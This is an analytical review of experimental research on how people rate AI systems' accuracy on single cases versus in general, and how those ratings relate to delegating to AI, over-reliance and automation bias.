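Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that case ratings of a chatbot can be well above the truth. Testing whether a general rating would have been closer requires a study that collects both. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this. In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT (the May 2024 version of GPT-4o) to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, and had to send it at least one message per problem. After each problem, they rated their confidence in their answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. In a second study, 245 people did the same with ChatGPT and 207 worked without it, and the researchers promised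 a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Actually right | Average confidence | Estimated total | Confidence minus total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first study | 65% | 81% | 83% | −2 |
| With ChatGPT, second study | 67% | 85% | 86% | −1 |
| Without AI, second study | 49% | 75% | 68% | +7 |

(Fernandes and colleagues report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The averages here combine the two in proportion to how often each occurred.)

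People who worked alone rated their single answers higher than their total, as in earlier quiz research. With ChatGPT, this pattern disappeared because the estimated total was 18 points higher than without it, while confidence in single answers was only about 10 points higher. Both ratings were then 16 to 19 points too high, so it hardly matters which was closer to the truth. The promise of a bonus didn't make the estimates more accurate. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies).

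In these studies people rated their own answers rather than ChatGPT, so the ratings can't directly confirm or refute AI optimism. For many participants, though, the two were nearly the same. In the first study, 145 of the 246 said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, pasting in the questions and not examining its answers critically. Someone who copies an answer and feels 80% sure of it is about 80% sure of ChatGPT. If AI looked better on single cases whatever the task, these people should have been more confident in their single answers than in their totals.

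They were also poor at spotting errors. In the first study, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Participants averaged 0.62 on the measure that gives Ben a 1 and Asha a 0.5, and 36 of them did no better than chance. People who worked without AI in the second study scored 0.61, so ChatGPT raised users' confidence without noticeably changing how well they knew when to doubt an answer.

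Fernandes and colleagues asked participants in the first study how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve alone. The average estimate rose from 16.5 before the task to 17.7 after it, while ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Some people must have entered impossible numbers, because the answers vary more than answers between 0 and 20 can. But the estimate also rose in two subgroups without this problem, from 16.5 to 17.7 among people who scored exactly 14 and from 16.3 to 18.0 among those who scored 16. Working through single cases therefore made participants' general opinion of ChatGPT less accurate. In the income experiment, single cases seem to have moved people toward the truth instead, probably because they had started below it.

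### High expectations of AI in general

That low starting point may be unusual. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found high expectations of AI in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". Those who never learned any actual scores rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves, but rated another person only 0.8 points above themselves.

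The other workers saw the true scores after every set. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the people they stood in for, so the workers should eventually have rated the two alike. The ratings came close, but after 15 rounds of feedback the workers still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. When an AI was good at one topic, they also expected it to be good at the others, more than they did when a person was, even though the AI's scores varied as much between topics as people's did. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Someone with this bias could rate an AI accurately overall and still rate it too highly on its worst topic.

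Expectations were about as high a year and a half later. Before the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants expected to solve 11.6 of the 20 logic problems without AI and expected ChatGPT to solve 16.5. That is a lead of roughly a quarter of the questions, the same as in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment. By contrast, the no-information group rated the income program 7 points below themselves in general, perhaps because judging people's incomes seems to call for more human judgment than trivia or logic, or because agreeing with statements about an unknown program is different from predicting a score.

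When general expectations are as high as they were in the logic experiment, rating the AI even higher on single cases would take people further from the truth. ChatGPT solved 68% of the logic problems in 2024, so an expectation of 83% was 15 points too high. But the same expectation can become too low as models improve. It would be 12 points too low for a newer model that solves 19 of the 20 problems.

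### Judging a case by how hard it is for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked people for the percentage chance that the AI got a problem right, and paid them for accurate answers. Asking this in the income experiment would have settled much of the uncertainty about it. The 414 problems came from an international mathematics test for school students, and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of August 2023) solved 82% of them. In December 2023, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and predicted ChatGPT's success on each without seeing its answers.

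On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, close to its actual success rate. But their predictions for single problems fell from about 90% on those people find easiest to 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty. They therefore overestimated it by about 10 points on the easiest problems and underestimated it by about 15 on the hardest. In 43% of the predictions, people gave it a 100% chance.

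Dreyfuss and Raux call this "human projection" and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If 80% of people fail a problem but the AI fails it only 20% of the time, someone with a *λ* of 0.5 expects the AI to fail it 50% of the time. If only 4% of people fail a problem and the AI again fails it 20% of the time, the same person expects the AI to fail it 12% of the time. These errors can cancel out across a test, so the average prediction can be right even when most of the individual predictions are wrong.

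Projection could have contributed to the gap in the income experiment if most of the records looked easy. But it explains at most part of the gap, because ratings of the program varied so little between records.

Projection also affects what people learn from an AI's results. In the same experiment, people lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one. That would be reasonable for a student, who probably can't do hard problems if they can't do easy ones, but it made little sense for this version of ChatGPT, whose success didn't depend on how hard humans found a problem. Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents answers from a parenting chatbot called Dewey. The answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. When someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is a more understandable mistake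 than one about baby food. Parents' beliefs in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the less understandable mistakes, and fewer parents then asked for a link to it (39% against 49%).

Longer experience doesn't necessarily correct this. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people 60 problems to hand to either a human or an AI, and told them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. At the end, 34% of the people who had dealt with an AI with a name and a human manner chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who had dealt with an AI presented as a "black box". So people can partly overcome projection, and making the AI seem less human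 appears to help, although each group had fewer than 60 people.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and the finding that its success was unrelated to how hard people find a problem applies only to these problems. Dreyfuss and Raux cite 2024 research in which AI agents still struggled with tasks that people find easy and managed some that they find hard.

### Judging a case by earlier answers

People also judge how likely an AI is to get a question right by how it answered others. In a study by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, people estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs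 of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, presumably because they saw no connection between the two.

When people do see a connection between two tasks, it can mislead them. The model Llama-2 correctly calculated a quantity in an economics problem, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a soccer match, then failed an almost identically worded problem. For a human, success on the first task in each pair would have been good evidence of success on the second.

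Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight larger models. They scored each prediction as follows, where *b* is the person's belief that the answer will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one:

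score = *y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

They then scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. With *α* at 1, both kinds of answer count equally, and a sensible person would use the model whenever *b* is above 50%. With *α* at 99, the person should use it only when *b* is at least 99%. Of the models, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best when *α* was 1 (0.569, against 0.466 for the weakest model) and worst when *α* was 99 (0.379, against 0.392 for that model).

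The second difference is tiny, so the reversal is less striking than how low all the scores are when errors are heavily penalized. The score then depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so 0.38 means that people would give a model roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it fails. These are also predictions about people, not people's own ratings of GPT-4. The survey asked about unnamed, hypothetical models, and participants saw only one earlier answer at a time, while a regular user sees hundreds. Vafa and colleagues expect that people's generalizations may change as they understand language models better.

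### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

People who can see an AI's answers can also use the shortcut of comparing them with their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with 301 people who predicted whether someone at a speed dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the first twenty cases because people tend to feel sure about them. The majority's answer was right in fourteen of these cases and wrong in six.

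Each participant worked with one of three versions of the AI. All three were right in fourteen of the twenty cases, but one agreed with the majority's answers in 40% of the cases, another in 70% and the third in all of them. Nobody learned which answers were correct. People who worked with a more agreeable AI judged it to be more accurate, competent and reliable. They also followed it more in ten further cases, where all three versions gave identical answers, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

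The design makes the mistake easy to see. The version that always agreed with the majority also made all six of the majority's errors, so a typical participant could learn nothing from it. People put the least trust in the version that agreed least, although it was right in all six of those cases and wrong only where the majority was right. Someone who could tell when to rely on it would have gained the most from it.

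In a second experiment, Lu and Yin gave 466 new participants twenty cases, then told them that the AI had been right in either 50% or 80% of those cases. How far participants then followed the AI depended mainly on this figure, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. But people can't use a single overall figure to identify which of the next ten answers is wrong.

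## Whether the gap leads people to rely on AI when it is wrong

AI optimism would do the most damage if it made people rely on an AI in cases it gets wrong. Suppose a benefits officer rates the income program at 65% in general but 75% on the record in front of her. Because of the higher rating, she hands over the record instead of judging it herself. The program gets it wrong, but she would have got it right. The gap causes over-reliance only if all of this happens. In the income experiment, ratings rose on single records, and people who raised their rating of the program handed over more records. The results don't show that they made more mistakes as a result, and the trend was slightly in the other direction.

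### From a higher rating to a handed-over case

Spitzer and Holstein used logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a participant would hand over a record. Their main predictors were the two discrepancies for that record (case rating minus general rating), one for the program and one for the participant herself. The core of the model is:

log-odds of handing over = *β*₀ + *β*ₛ × self discrepancy + *β*ₐ × AI discrepancy

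Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each coefficient is easy to convert into a multiplier on the odds. For participants without charts, the coefficient was 1.119 for the AI discrepancy and −3.066 for the self discrepancy, both clearly different from zero.

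| Change from the general rating | Calculation | Odds of handing over the record |
|---|---|---|
| Program rated 9.8 points higher | *e*^(1.119 × 0.098) | × 1.12 |
| Self rated 10 points higher | *e*^(−3.066 × 0.1) | × 0.74 |
| Self rated 10 points lower | *e*^(3.066 × 0.1) | × 1.36 |

So a gap of average size has little effect. Someone who would otherwise hand over six of the twelve records would hand over about 6.3. The no-information group also rated itself 2.7 points higher on the records than in general (a difference that chance could explain), which reduces how many records people hand over. Together, the two changes multiply the odds of handing over a record by only 1.03. The link was stronger in the groups with charts.

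Odds are safer to use here than percentages because the paper gives conflicting figures for how often people delegated. The regression's intercept of −1.810 implies that a typical participant who saw no charts and whose ratings hadn't changed delegated about 14% of the records, but the paper's graphs of delegation start at 60% or higher. The graphs may be mislabeled, since their range fits the predictions of a different regression, the one for team performance.

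The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the earlier paper on this experiment, the odds of handing over a record roughly doubled when participants rated the program 10 points higher. Both papers analyze the same choices, and a participant's general rating is the same for all twelve records, so subtracting it from the ratings of single records shouldn't weaken the effect this much. Perhaps the researchers standardized the discrepancies, so that the coefficient of 1.119 is the effect of one standard deviation (something like 19 points) rather than 100 points. A 9.8-point gap would then multiply the odds by about 1.8, and a person who hands over six records would hand over almost eight. The later paper doesn't mention standardizing and defines ratings as numbers from 0 to 1, so the natural reading is that the gap multiplies the odds by 1.12, but that may be too low.

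The link between higher ratings and delegation is a correlation. Participants set the sliders and made their choice for the same record, so someone who had already decided to hand it over may have moved the program's slider up to match. Spitzer and Holstein suggest that justifying a choice could raise the rating. To show that a higher rating causes delegation, an experimenter would have to raise the ratings that some randomly chosen participants give the program and see whether they hand over more records than the others.

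The discrepancy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose Omar gives the program 50% in general and 70% on a record, while Lena gives it 85% both times. Omar has a discrepancy of 20 points and Lena has none, yet Lena rates the program higher on this record and has more reason to delegate it. (The regression partly accounts for this by allowing for some people delegating more than others.) The choice should depend mostly on how people rate the program compared with themselves on the record. The no-information group began by rating the program 7 points below themselves and ended by rating the two equally, so a small change in either rating could then change whether they delegate.

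### From handed-over cases to mistakes

To measure team performance, the researchers counted a choice as correct if whoever took the record, the program or the participant, judged it correctly. The AI discrepancy had a coefficient of 0.162 (*p* = 0.073), which is not significant. If that estimate is accurate, a 9.8-point gap raises the chance of a correct choice from about 77.2% to 77.5%. Even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, that gap would reduce the odds of a correct choice by less than 1%.

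This is roughly what to expect when the program is better than the people using it. If the program's 77% accuracy and people's 57% in the pre-test hold for the records in the experiment, the records that only the program gets right outnumber those that only the person gets right by 20 per hundred. Someone who hands over a few extra records at random will therefore gain on average. The self-ratings fit this too. Rating oneself 10 points higher on a record than in general was associated with about 3.5% lower odds of a correct choice, probably because people then kept records they should have handed over.

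The same gap could do harm if the program were worse. If people were right 77% of the time and the program 57%, each extra randomly chosen record they handed to the program would lower the number of right answers by 0.2 on average, instead of raising it.

Spitzer and Holstein see a "disconnect" because the discrepancies had much larger effects on delegation than on performance. Some of that difference is to be expected, since handing over a record changes the result only if the program and the person would give different answers. Someone who hands over ten more records at random can expect only two more right answers. But the researchers have a point, because someone who could pick out the records that only the program gets right would get ten more right answers by handing over ten of them. Participants' higher ratings of the program were evidently not a very good guide to which records those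 were.

None of this measures over-reliance directly. There are four kinds of record, and handing one over is a mistake for only one of them.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right alone | Handing over makes no difference | Handing over is over-reliance |
| Participant wrong alone | Handing over helps | Handing over makes no difference |

The performance regression combines all four kinds of record, so a gain on some records could hide over-reliance on others. Participants judged every record themselves in the second round, so the researchers could count each kind and check whether people with a large gap handed over more of the records in the top right cell. The paper doesn't report this check.

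### Ratings and reliance in other experiments

Other studies find that people use an AI more when they think highly of it on the task at hand. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a team-building retreat. Before each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI, and could then ask for the AI's suggestions, which they did for 81% of the events. A one-standard-deviation increase in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5.

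In the income experiment, the self discrepancy had nearly three times the effect of the AI discrepancy. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports that beliefs about the AI's accuracy mattered more than self-confidence across 7,200 choices by 240 people, possibly because those participants could learn from feedback how often the AI was right, so their beliefs about it had some basis. People in the income experiment knew little about the program and may have given more weight to what they thought they could do themselves.

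In the same study, people revised their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. Someone whose estimate should fall from 80% to 70% after a run of errors might lower it only to 75%. Their beliefs also carried over from one kind of task to the next. So if people start with too high an opinion of an AI on single cases, a few visible mistakes may not be enough to correct it.

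However, rating an adviser more highly doesn't always change people's decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. There is no right answer to how much one should donate, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the AI too much.

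Trust can also affect how people feel about their work without affecting its quality. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants' trust in delegating to AI, measured beforehand, correlated with how well they understood the work and how they felt about it, but not with how complete or valid the results were. One skeptical designer with no expertise in the task produced a notebook that was 63% complete, yet rated their success and confidence at 1 out of 5 each. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence that trust doesn't affect quality, but it is consistent with the performance regression.

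### Automation bias without an inflated opinion

Spitzer and Holstein write that overestimating an AI's competence can lead to automation bias. They also cite a 2025 review by Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, to support the claim that people frequently follow AI advice even when it is wrong. But people can make these errors even when they judge the AI's competence accurately.

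Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency, which is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. For example, a pharmacist might know that her software catches 95% of dangerous drug combinations. On a quiet morning, she also checks each prescription herself. When six customers are waiting, she checks only the prescriptions the software flags, and misses a dangerous combination it overlooked, even though her opinion of the software was correct.

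Organizations can also build reliance into their routines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. An error in an automated decision aid set off the failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them more likely. A soldier may follow such a practice without having any particular opinion of the system.

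The event-planning experiment offers some evidence that how well people check an AI's advice doesn't depend on their confidence in it. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed a key step from each of the AI's plans. Participants who took the advice included that step in only 15% of their own plans, compared with 30% for those who declined it. Confidence in the AI, rated before each event, did not predict who would include the missing step. This suggests that people overlooked the step because the AI's plan looked finished, whatever they thought of the AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, since participants chose whether to ask for advice, and few people in either group included the step. The advice was still useful overall. Plans covered 55% of the steps in a reference answer when participants had asked for help and 27% when they hadn't.

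Beliefs about AI do have some effect on how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify airplanes with the help of a human or AI decision aid. People's answers depended partly on how competent they were told the aid was and on how much they trusted AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those with the most. Rating an AI too highly may therefore be one of several causes of automation bias.

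The income experiment couldn't measure automation bias because it hid the program's answers, so participants had nothing to accept or check. They also had just one task and a minimum of ten seconds per record, which is nearly the opposite of the busy conditions in which complacency appears. Because they had no experience of the program, they couldn't have become used to it being right.

### When people can see the wrong answer

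The clearest recent evidence that people accept wrong answers from an AI comes from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, a total of 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online texts rarely mention, and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. (Newer models often got most of them right, though all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest.)

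In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could ask it. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined. In the last experiment, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

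| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
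| Advice always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The reminders appeared only when money was at stake.)

This is over-reliance even on the strict definition, because people did better alone. Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI. They were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so the AI must have led them to get about 18 fewer questions right per hundred, rather than merely filling in answers they would otherwise have left blank.

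In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when it was. With equal gains and losses, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who feels 73.5% sure should therefore answer. People with the AI weren't gambling against their own judgment; their judgment was wrong, because they got only 17% right. (People without it took worse gambles by their own estimate, since they answered 79% of the questions at an average confidence of 38.)

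So an inflated opinion about a particular answer can lead to mistakes. But that opinion differs from a case rating in the income experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues asked people about their own answers after they had seen the AI's, and didn't ask how good the AI was in general. If people also thought the AI would be right about three times in four in general, they had no gap. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, whether having an answer available made it feel easier to commit to one, or whether the answer's fluency kept them from noticing their doubts.

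It may even have been reasonable for participants to expect the AI to be right. Most people's experience of chatbots comes from questions that chatbots answer well, and nobody had told the participants that the researchers had picked questions that chatbots answer badly. The experiments show what happens when such an expectation is wrong, but they don't measure how often it is wrong. Participants did somewhat better when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another) and got more answers right. This agrees with older research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people over-relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for their accuracy.

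### The same teams delegating and taking advice

The trivia tournament is the best available comparison between delegating to an AI and taking its advice, because the same players did both. Gor and colleagues reported in July 2026 that teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.5% of the time and kept a wrong answer when an AI had the right one 3.7% of the time.

The rate of over-reliance is low partly because the researchers counted many cases in which teams had little temptation to switch answers. In an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different totals, Gor and colleagues break down 666 cases in which the team's first answer was right. At least one of the team's two AI teammates agreed in 604 of them. In the other 62, teams gave up their correct answer 12.9% of the time. Agreement from an AI could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and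 the other had the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases.

About half the time, teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in one. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and it was right in 73.4% of these cases. They accepted many wrong answers, but this wasn't over-reliance when a team had nothing better.

When delegating, teams tended to trust an AI for too long. They muted it too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. By the time they muted it, the AI had often already lost them points. This is a strict standard, because finding the best moment requires knowing the AI's future answers, while real teams must see some mistakes before they can suspect a problem. Muting still gained them 79% of the points that perfect timing would have. Over-reliance is probably a greater risk when people can't see the answer first, but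 the two measures are too different to establish this.

Nobody in the tournament rated the AIs in general and then on single questions, so the results don't link any of these mistakes to AI optimism. Muting also lasted for the rest of the game, so it depended more on a team's overall opinion of an AI than on how the team thought it would do on the next question. That opinion had a factual basis, since an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it.

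### Using AI more than people expect to

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern in people's behavior that resembles the gap in their ratings. The researchers gave 498 people four simple tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with a chatbot below the answer box. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with an AI.

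| Tasks | Expected to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

For five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of people expected to use AI, but between 21% and 54% did. People used AI more once they had a task to finish, just as participants in the income experiment rated the program higher once they had a record in front of them.

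The resemblance has limits. The researchers compared different people, so the study doesn't show that any individual used AI more than they predicted. The people making predictions had also read the particular task, so the study compares an imagined choice with a real one, not a general opinion with a specific one. The box on the screen also made the chatbot very convenient, and the study counted it as use even when participants only checked an answer or were curious.

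This extra use also did not mean accepting more errors. When a further 1,001 people did the tasks either alone or with AI, the researchers discarded as wrong or poor 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people using AI. But AI saved people less time than they expected, 7.5 seconds per task instead of 55.7. On the easier versions of the tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower, partly because writing a prompt took so long. They expected another, highly intelligent participant to save them only about 11 seconds, so their high expectations were specific to AI, although they concerned its speed rather than its accuracy.

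A final experiment suggests that habit may also matter. People who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Yu and colleagues also found that the AI users were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Using AI may have changed their opinion of it, or they may simply have kept doing what they had been doing. If the cause was habit, reliance could grow even if people's view of the AI's ability stayed the same.

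### Which links hold

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People rate an AI higher on single cases than in general | Shown in one experiment, with doubts about the measurement | Ratings of the income program |
| People who raise their rating hand over more cases | Shown as a correlation | Delegation regression |
| The higher rating causes them to hand over more | Plausible | Nobody has randomly raised the ratings |
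| The extra cases include ones the AI gets wrong and the person would have got right | Untested | The performance regression doesn't separate these cases |
| People follow wrong answers they can see, even when they would have done better alone | Shown, but not as a result of the gap | Film questions |

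## Whether information about the AI's accuracy closes the gap

If people misjudge a program because they know too little about it, showing them how often it is right should help. Spitzer and Holstein report that performance information by itself "uniquely eliminated" AI optimism, while charts about incomes, or both kinds of charts together, did not. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that the average gap was probably smaller with performance charts than with no charts, but mainly because participants began with a higher opinion of the program. The experiment also does not establish that performance charts worked better than the others.

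### A higher starting point

The gap was 6.8 points smaller with performance charts than without them because the general rating was 7.1 points higher (72.0% against 64.9%), while the case rating was only 0.3 points higher (75.0% against 74.7%). The charts therefore did not reduce AI optimism if the term means rating a program too highly on single cases.

The accuracy figures may not have raised the general rating. The data group's general rating was almost as high (71.4%), although its charts contained nothing about the program. Perhaps studying any charts for a minute makes people think that computers are suited to guessing incomes.

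Among the three groups that saw charts, the performance group gave the lowest case ratings, 2.9 points below the data group and 4.9 points below the group with both kinds of charts. The accuracy figures may not explain why its ratings were lower once people saw the records, because the group with both kinds of charts had the same figures and gave the highest case ratings of all.

In the performance group, positive and negative gaps came closer to canceling out, but individual participants' two ratings were hardly more consistent. Based on the published statistics, the gaps in this group had a standard deviation of about 16 points, practically the same as without charts. With an average gap of 3 points, this implies that roughly a third of the group still had a gap of at least 15 points in either direction.

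### Comparing the groups with each other

Spitzer and Holstein tested whether each group's gap differed from zero. They found a significant gap in three groups but not in the fourth, and concluded that the fourth differed from the others. This is a common mistake. Suppose two groups have average gaps of 5.0 and 4.5 points, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of 2.4 points. The first gap is significant at the usual threshold and the second isn't, but they differ by only half a point, which is too little to conclude that the second group is free of the bias.

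A gap may also be real but non-significant because the test was too weak to detect it. The 95% confidence interval for the performance group's gap runs from about −1 to +7 points, so the true gap could be as large as the 6.5-point gap in the data group, which the researchers called optimism.

To find out whether two groups differ, one has to test the difference. Spitzer and Holstein don't report such tests, but their *t*-values are enough for an approximate one. A *t*-value is the gap divided by its standard error, so dividing the gap by *t* gives the standard error (SE):

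*z* = (gap₁ − gap₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard error is 9.8 / 4.60 = 2.13 points for the no-information group and 3.0 / 1.46 = 2.05 points for the performance group. The difference of 6.8 points has a standard error of 2.96, which gives a *z* of 2.3, above the 1.96 threshold for significance. The table gives the results for all three comparisons.

| Performance group compared with | Its gap is smaller by | *z* | *p* |
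|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 6.8 points | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Both kinds of charts | 5.5 points | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Data information | 3.5 points | 1.3 | 0.21 |

Only the first difference is significant, and it wouldn't be after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers applied to their own results. A single test of whether the four gaps differ gives a *p* of about 0.11. The researchers would have needed about 300 people per group, rather than 60, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.5 points between the performance and data groups.

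The group with both kinds of charts is the bigger problem for their claim. Among people without data charts, the gap was 6.8 points smaller for those who saw performance charts. Among people with data charts, it was 2.0 points larger. Averaged across the two comparisons, performance charts reduced the gap by 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6.5-point reduction to a 1.7-point increase. Performance charts might work only when shown alone. Everyone with charts had to study them for at least a minute, so people with both kinds may have spent half as long on the accuracy figures. Or the small gap in the group with only performance charts may be partly due to luck.

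### Charts and the choice to delegate

The performance group appears to have handed over more cases than the no-information group, even though it had lost its AI optimism. In Spitzer and Holstein's regression, its odds of delegating a record were about 2.8 times those of the no-information group when ratings hadn't changed from the general ones (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 7). Data charts alone cut the odds to about 0.4 times those of the no-information group. The size of the gap doesn't explain the choices in either case. The difference may arise because people who have just studied how income varies with education feel better able to judge incomes, while people who have studied the program's success rates have learned that it is usually right.

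The charts also strengthened the link between ratings and choices. The table shows how the odds of handing over a record change when someone rates the program, or herself, 10 points higher on that record than in general.

| Group | Program rated 10 points higher | Self rated 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| No information | × 1.12 | × 0.74 |
| Data information | × 1.22 | × 0.63 |
| Performance information | × 1.39 | × 0.66 |
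| Both | × 1.26 | × 0.69 |

(If the researchers standardized the ratings, all these effects are larger, but the order of the groups is the same.)

All the differences from the no-information group are significant except the last one for self-ratings. Spitzer and Holstein suggest that charts give people reference points, so that a change in a rating seems more relevant to the decision. People with charts may also have chosen less haphazardly. If someone without charts sets the sliders thoughtfully and then more or less guesses whether to delegate, her ratings will predict her choices poorly.

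The researchers found no sign that people's ratings of the program were good guides, so acting on them more may not help. None of the three kinds of information significantly changed the link between these ratings and joint performance, although the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a small effect. They conclude that information "changes how much people delegate without proportionally affecting how effectively they delegate".

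This result seems to conflict with the team's earlier study of the same participants. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, published in final form in 2025, reports that access to such information significantly improved the joint performance of person and program. The two results can both be true, because the earlier analysis tested whether people with charts did better, while the later one tested whether a given rise in someone's rating was more likely to lead to a correct result if she had charts. Even in the later regression, a typical participant with both kinds of charts made a correct choice about 82% of the time, compared with 77% for one without charts, although chance could explain that difference. So it would be wrong to cite the 2026 paper as evidence that showing people an AI's accuracy is useless, since the charts may well have helped without closing the gap.

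### One figure for the whole program

The performance charts broke accuracy down by education, occupation and so on, but developers more often advertise a single figure. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a figure. In the study, 94 people, most of them students in Germany, decided whether two photos showed the same man. Each person judged 192 pairs, a quarter of them without help and the rest with a prediction of "match" or "mismatch". The researchers told participants that the predictions came from three programs, one right 95% of the time, one right 70% of the time and one of unknown accuracy. In fact, the same program made all the predictions and was right on about 93% of the pairs.

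The stated accuracy made no significant difference to how well people did. They did best with the program of unknown accuracy. Both this program and the "95%" one significantly improved on working without help, while the improvement with the "70%" program just missed significance (*p* = 0.056). The income experiment had the same pattern, with a significant result in some groups but not in one. But Kokje and colleagues also compared the programs with each other, and didn't claim that the low figure had removed the benefit.

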